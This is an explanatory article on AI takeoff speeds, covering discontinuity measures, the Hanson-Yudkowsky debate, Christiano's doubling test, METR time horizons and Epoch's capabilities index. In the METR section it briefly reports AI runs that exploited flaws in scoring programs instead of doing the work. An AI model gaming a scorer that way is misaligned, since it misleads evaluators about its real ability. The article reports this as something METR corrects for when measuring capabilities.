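# Gradual and Sudden Growth in AI Capabilities, and How Slow Trends Produce Large Effects

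## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean

AI capabilities are what artificial intelligence systems can do, such as translating a document, writing working software or proving a theorem. They have grown for decades, and researchers disagree about how they will keep growing. Some expect improvement to continue at about the pace of recent years. Others expect it to speed up smoothly as AI does more of the work of building better AI. Still others expect a single advance to make one system far more capable than any before it. Which of these happens will affect how much warning people get before AI becomes very powerful, and whether lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones.

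Much of the argument concerns the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People describe takeoffs as gradual or sudden, slow or fast, as if these words marked the ends of a single scale. In fact they run together at least four questions, and an answer to one doesn't fix the answers to the rest:

- When does powerful AI arrive?
- How fast does capability grow once it has arrived?
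- Does capability grow without jumps?
- How fast does the world change as a result?

### Dates, speeds, jumps and effects

The British mathematician I. J. Good thought that by the end of the twentieth century someone would probably build a machine far cleverer than any person. The website Boys Who Cried AI fairly lists this among its failed predictions. But the missed date has no bearing on his separate claim that such a machine, once built, would very quickly lead to better ones.

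Effects on the world should also be timed separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many forecasts have since moved much earlier, so the years themselves matter less than the 69-year gap between two milestones that sound almost alike. Part of that gap is probably an artefact of wording, since rephrasing a question about a single milestone can shift the answers by ten to 15 years. Another part comes from the time respondents expect it to take to put a capability to use.

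People most often confuse speed with continuity. Growth can be very fast and still contain no jump, as in a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* summarise. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that can automate all of them. The model is driven by effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. His median guess is that full automation needs about 3,000 times more effective compute than 20% automation, and that effective compute will grow about twentyfold a year during takeoff. At that rate, takeoff lasts a little under three years. It lasts half a year under more aggressive guesses and 16 years under more conservative ones.

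Davidson calls these conclusions very tentative. He assumes that companies put each new system to work without delay, so its effects keep pace with its capabilities. He did not build any jumps into the model. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though no point on it is much higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

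The Eiffel Tower shows the reverse, a sudden jump in a slow trend. The record height of human structures had been rising for thousands of years when the tower opened in 1889. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for jumps in the history of technology, estimates that reaching the tower's height at the earlier pace would have taken roughly 10,000 more years.

### The shapes of growth

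An advance is a jump only if it is larger than the pattern of past growth gave people reason to expect. The four quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 after one year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 |

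Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, here 100%, so the doubling time (how long the quantity takes to double) stays at one year. In the faster-than-exponential row, the yearly multiplier rises from 2 in the first year to 3 in the second and 7 in the sixth. S-shaped growth starts out close to exponential, then slows as it nears a limit.

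These shapes are hard to tell apart early on. After two years, the exponential quantity is at 4 and the S-shaped one is at 3.8, a difference smaller than ordinary measurement error. Four years later, the exponential quantity is almost four times the S-shaped one.

Hyperbolic growth, one kind of faster-than-exponential growth, comes up often in arguments about AI. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Then infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical quantity can grow that way, so any real hyperbolic trend must eventually depart from the curve, and the formula can't be used to predict when. World output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, so people can describe the Industrial Revolution as either a continuation of the trend or an explosion.

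Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic vertical axis. Each equal step up this axis multiplies the value by the same amount, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, so it appears as a straight line. Linear growth flattens over time, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward.

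The line is straight on a logarithmic chart because the percentage growth rate is constant, but the amount added each year keeps growing. In the table, the exponential quantity gains 32 in its sixth year, more than the 31 it gained in the first five years combined, yet the logarithmic chart shows the same rise in the sixth year as in the first. Two people can therefore both read the same data correctly when one sees "steady" growth on a logarithmic chart and the other sees "explosive" growth on a linear one.

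### How big is a jump?

The mathematical meaning of "continuous" is no help in defining a jump. As Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out, an unbroken curve can describe even the most abrupt takeoff, provided the curve is steep enough. AI Impacts uses a more practical measure, which is to ask how many years early an advance came:

size of the discontinuity = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last data point

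In the group's worked example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer jumps large. It calls a jump "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

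For an exponential trend, the same calculation works on the logarithms. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats each trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and relies on the researchers' own judgement of fit. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed years, the discontinuity is zero even if nothing improves for a century and then a single invention delivers all the progress predicted by the trend.

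Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate makes very different technologies comparable, but the result depends heavily on how steep the earlier trend was. Messages crossed the Atlantic at the speed of ships until 1858, so the first telegraph cable counts as a 2,085-year discontinuity. In a fast-moving field, a jump has to be much larger to count as the same number of years. If an AI capability had been doubling every year, a ten-year discontinuity would mean a system about a thousand times above the trend. A system eight times better than last year's would be only two years ahead, far below AI Impacts' threshold, though most people in the field would surely call it sudden. AI Impacts also found no jump above ten years in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, but that trend was fast, so quite large jumps could have fallen below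 the threshold.

The choice of measure and the choice of curve matter as well. The Eiffel Tower's 10,000 years shrink to 54 if it is compared with the tallest structures standing at the time rather than the tallest ever built. British Royal Navy battleships between 1637 and 1876 show eleven moderate jumps in tonnage and six in weight if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola. Changing the curve also takes the SS Great Eastern, an enormous passenger ship of the 1850s, from about 400 years ahead of its time to 11 or 13. The claim that progress was discontinuous is therefore incomplete unless the measure and the earlier curve are specified.

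### Where the debate came from

The argument for a very fast takeoff goes back to Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument covers what happens after the first such machine exists, but includes almost nothing about how AI would reach that point, which is what most of the later dispute has been about.

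In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself extremely quickly. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps them to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he found was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team began building computer tools that would help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually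 accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had never really closed, because whatever does the improving stays almost fixed. Evolution can build a better amoeba without the amoeba improving evolution, and people invented writing and science without redesigning the human brain. An AI able to rewrite its own design would improve the very thing doing the improving. He expected that a weak system would get nowhere, much as a chimpanzee would if told to redesign its own brain, while a strong enough one would follow a path unlike anything in Earth's history.

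Hanson thought future growth could be very fast. He extrapolated from the growth spurts that came with farming and industry to an economy that might double every month, and part of Yudkowsky's complaint was that Hanson predicted this figure whatever the next big invention was. But Hanson doubted that one small project could pull far ahead of everyone else. That doubt concerns concentration of power, which people have confused with speed ever since.

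The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its first standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, lists his three cases for the passage from human-level machines to radically superhuman ones: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks apparently has no name.) Bostrom wrote the speed as a fraction:

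rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after the "crossover", the point beyond which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, without ruling out a slow one. Grace set the argument out in ten steps and said she didn't think it held. The equation is true by definition, so Bostrom's conclusion depends entirely on guesses about how optimization power and recalcitrance will change.

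### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate with an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. Its most lasting contribution was a test that anyone can check against economic statistics. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay. Yudkowsky disputed *Takeoff Speeds* at length.

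The test compares growth of about 19% a year, which doubles output in four years, with growth of 100% a year, which doubles it in one. At 3% a year, close to the normal pace of recent decades, world output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows at about six times its usual rate, and then it grows faster still. A "fast" takeoff reaches the one-year doubling without first going through those four years.

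AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. It found one apparent case of fast growth between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in 4,000, and judged an earlier case around the beginning of agriculture more likely than not. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, and two doubtful cases are too few to establish a base rate, but they show that Christiano's threshold for "fast" is near the limit of what has happened in history.

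A takeoff can pass the test and still feel abrupt. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can perfectly replace human workers and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year as AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is about one eightieth of human output. AI's growth over those four years nearly doubles the economy, and any ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet three years before AI output matches human output, AI supplies under 4% of the world's output, and many people might not notice it.

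Christiano's test also measures AI's effects rather than its capability. It would not detect an extremely capable AI that nobody had yet put to work, because output would not have changed.

### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

The name "slow takeoff" has caused years of confusion. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, recalls long taking it as a claim about calendar time, when Christiano meant that progress would be smooth. Christiano also expected powerful AI later than many others did, which added to the confusion. The two views are independent, and Raemon weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster in calendar time, since AI would contribute to AI research throughout. He worried that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

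Writers who use "slow" for a length of time also disagree about the length. Bostrom meant decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, meant years or decades. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, defines it as "months or years", which was Bostrom's definition of moderate. A two-year takeoff would be slow for the textbook and for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but moderate for Bostrom. Under Christiano's test, it could be slow or not, depending on what the economy had done first.

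Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate but too long to catch on. All these pairs describe only whether there are jumps, so a forecast also needs a duration and a date. Better terms won't end the argument either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share definitions.

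## How fast AI capabilities have grown so far

To recognize a jump in AI capabilities, researchers need an earlier trend to compare it with, and therefore a measure that stays usable for years. Most AI tests don't last that long, because the best models soon score close to 100% and their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers get around this by measuring the length of the tasks an AI can complete, or by combining many short-lived tests into a single score. On both measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. Most of the disagreement is about how much faster, and at which tasks.

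### How to compute a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) Each AI attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI exploited a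 flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α ÷ β. The 80% time horizon is the t at which p = 80%.

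In METR's original data the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have these chances:

| Time a human expert needs | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 14% |

This model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It completes four in five tasks of 24 minutes and about one in seven tasks of 16 hours. Because the decline is so gradual, a modest gain in reliability greatly increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

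The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task. They are often mistaken for how long the AI can work alone, but an AI that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. The AI's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

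### Doubling times since 2019

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends on the starting year and the set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
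|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For the longest period, METR combined the new results with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

Some of the faster recent growth comes from the change of tasks. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the old tasks also give a shorter doubling time for more recent models, so the acceleration isn't only a result of the new set. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, because only 11 of the 14 models were the best available when they came out, and the estimate from 2024 onwards uses fewer still.

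Forecasters have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. GPT-5 fell far short of eight hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and found no very large jumps.

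*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for some acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

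### How far to trust the hours

The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in METR's set, which left too few failures to pin down the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

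The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope.

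An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and growth would look slower than it was. Guesses about very long tasks could make the line either too steep or too shallow.

A subtler problem is that a task that takes people ten times longer may not be much harder for an AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a person needs doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. In their curve, difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises steadily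 outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Growth seemed fastest between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On the enlarged set of tasks, the horizon rose from about five minutes to about an hour. This twelvefold gain in nine months was mostly in the range where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, the best horizon grew a little more than fivefold. Some of the apparent surge of 2024 was therefore probably a quirk of the scale. But fivefold growth in nine months is still a doubling time of under four months, in a range where Nguyen and Fithian find nothing wrong with the scale. They also don't dispute the exponential trend, and they point out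 that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

These results don't show how well AI does outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AI also does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic scorer. METR's human times come from experts who start each task with little background, as a new employee would, so an eight-hour task may take much less time for somebody who knows the project.

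### Measurement in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements on 20 November 2026 and warned that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. A working week is about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, although the two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable.

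The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but most of their human times are estimates. To time one attempt, METR would have to pay an expert for a week or more, and it needs several attempts to get a reliable average. Measurements of very long time horizons therefore now depend heavily on estimates of how long the work would take a person.

METR also tried tasks whose success a program can't check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether they would use them and found none useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The designs show signs of improvement, though. Faisal reports that every model's designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above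 the bar". With so few judgement tasks, nobody can yet say how fast that improvement is.

The investor and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons are far shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI, he estimated that the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting the same models' general benchmark scores into METR horizons gave estimates of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

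Both estimates in this comparison are uncertain. If 80% horizons are about a fifth of 50% horizons, an 80% horizon of six to nine hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 30 to 45 hours, well into the range where METR distrusted its older tasks. Staff may also give an AI jobs that nobody could finish as described. If a fifth of the jobs were like that, no AI could succeed on more than 80% of them. But even a tenfold error would leave a three- or fourfold gap, and METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest a gap. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but evidence like this could eventually show that progress on tests and progress on real work are diverging.

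### One score from many tests

The group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, takes a broader approach. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a common version of the method, every model has an ability θ, every question has a difficulty b, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

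chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. An old benchmark for GPT-4 and a much harder one for GPT-5 can therefore help place both models on the same scale.

The ECI covers a wider range of abilities than time horizons do, but its points have no everyday meaning. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many tests. On the scale in the formula, a model gains as much ability when its chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 50% to 73% as when it rises from 73% to 88%. This convention is reasonable, but a different one would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

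Epoch AI has found that the best models gained about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. For a sense of scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, from GPT-5, at 150. At the earlier rate a gain of that size would take two and a half years, and at the later rate it takes 16 months. (The AI company Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index, has since seen its scores rise 1.9 times faster than before October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).)

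### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a bend in it will always match past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit is weak evidence that anything changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a stricter test, which is whether a curve fitted to early data predicts later data. The study uses four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
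- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which models must write working code

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves for the score y at time t.

| Curve | Formula or shape | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and for all others | Constant within each group |
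| Bent line | One straight line, or two if the data justify a break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a constant amount |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

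Because the time horizons are already logarithms, a straight line in this test means exponential growth in hours.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Companies began releasing such models in 2024 and trained them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. The reasoning split gives reasoning models a separate line, which can start higher and rise more steeply.

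To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to early data, such as the ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured how far off its predictions were over the following six months. It then refitted the curves with one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. It also tested predictions for just the next model and for the following three, nine and 12 months.

The researchers prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. They also removed single observations or short blocks of data to see whether a different curve would fit best. The broad conclusions stayed the same in all of these tests.

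Three of the four measures had accelerated: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The study is good evidence against a single straight line since 2023, but much weaker evidence about which accelerating curve is right.

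The study can't isolate reasoning itself as the cause, because over the same few months companies expanded reinforcement learning and let models do far more computation on each answer. "Reasoning models" is shorthand for all of these changes together.

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained them for such tight conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration. WeirdML is still a useful exception because a program can score its answers, as with most coding tests. Automatic checking alone therefore doesn't guarantee faster progress.

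### Was 2024 a jump?

The ECI trend line steepens around April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. The dates are consistent if reasoning models brought a jump in capabilities as well as faster growth afterward. Because the trend line has no breaks, it can only approximate a jump by steepening before it happens.

This also gives a rough size for the jump. The later trend gains about 7 points a year more than the earlier one, which adds up to about 3 points over the five months from April to September. If the steeper trend really began in September, the jump would have to account for those 3 points, which equal between four and five months of progress at the old rate of 8 points a year.

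METR's data could include a larger jump, but it would still be small by historical standards. At one doubling every seven months, the twelvefold rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have taken about 25 months. It took nine, so if the whole rise had happened in one leap, that leap would have been 16 months ahead of the trend. Other models came out during those nine months, so no single advance was that large. AI Impacts, whose method this calculation follows, counts a jump as moderate only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend.

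On this evidence, progress was gradual in that each new model stayed fairly close to the earlier trend, but the change in growth rate matters more. A doubling time of seven months gives roughly tenfold growth in two years, while one of 131 days gives almost fiftyfold. Somebody who planned around the older rate would be badly surprised after two years, even though there might never have been a sudden jump.

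The speed-up may be limited to fewer kinds of work than these figures suggest. Reinforcement learning requires telling success from failure thousands of times. A computer can test a program by running it or check a sum against the correct answer, but it can't easily judge whether a research plan is promising, and the plan's outcome may not be known for months. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their efforts. The three measures also aren't independent evidence of a speed-up, since the same kind of training could have raised all of them. METR has begun to measure other kinds of work with tasks on evaluation design and philosophy, but there is no long record of results on such work to compare with the ECI.

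### Chips and better methods

These trends depend on two main inputs, and neither obviously started growing faster in 2024. One is computing power. Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is still very fast, but capability accelerated while growth in its most expensive input slowed.

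The other input is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing power a given level of performance requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this requirement halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is equivalent to nearly tripling computing power each year. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of five to 14 months per halving, or about a 1.8-fold to fivefold gain a year. The data end before reasoning models appeared, so they don't measure how much newer training methods added.

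Multiplying the two central estimates gives about sevenfold annual growth in effective compute. This is only a rough guide, because companies use chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train their largest models. Sevenfold growth is well below the twentyfold a year that Davidson assumed for a takeoff.

Capability can accelerate without faster growth in either input if companies find a better use for the computing power they already have. Reinforcement learning was such a use, and it began with a small share of the total. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for a new kind of training can increase that amount tenfold just by reassigning chips. Once the share reaches 50%, reassignment can at most double it. After that, the new training can expand only as fast as the company adds chips or makes better use of them.

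## How smooth improvement produces abrupt results

Even if an AI improves at a steady rate, it can go within a year or two from almost never completing a particular job to usually completing it. Most jobs have many steps, and a mistake at any one of them can spoil the result, so a small change in the error rate per step makes a large difference to how often the AI completes the job.

### Long tasks and small errors

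Suppose a task has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right with probability p. Suppose too that a single mistake ruins the task, and that the steps are independent, meaning that a success on one step doesn't change the odds on the next. The AI then completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. The same reasoning gives the number of steps, n, at which it succeeds half the time:

pⁿ = ½, so n = ln(½) ÷ ln(p)

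| Chance of getting one step right | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing 100 steps | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Steps at which success is 50% | 14 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps an AI can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on such a test, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer.

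The next table follows one 100-step task while the error rate keeps halving.

| Steps at which success is 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing 100 steps | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 84% | 92% |

Three doublings take the AI from 6% to 71%. They take 21 months at the old pace of one every seven months, and 11 months at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Someone who tried the AI at the start and end of that period would probably say it had suddenly learned to do the job.

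### Errors that cluster and errors that get fixed

The formula doesn't account for an AI correcting its mistakes. If an AI gets 99% of steps right but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to check its work could therefore make an AI much more useful even if it made mistakes just as often.

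How well AI recovers from mistakes in practice is hard to establish. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. This suggested that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, seldom recovered from mistakes. It also implied that the tasks an agent can complete with 99% reliability are about 70 times shorter than those it can complete with 50% reliability. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon at 50% would have a 35-minute horizon at 99%.

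In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because further analysis suggested that the rate falls as a task proceeds. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% time horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

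Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others. The AI will succeed mostly on the easy long tasks, so the average failure rate will appear to fall with length even though each task's rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves alone can't rule out a failure rate that is constant, or even rising, within each task.

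Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when METR ran an AI on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent. Much of an AI's unreliability therefore depends on which task it gets. Because an AI masters tasks of the same length at different times, its average success rate rises more gradually than its success rate on a single task. On METR's fitted curves, the rise from 6% to 71% takes about six doublings instead of three.

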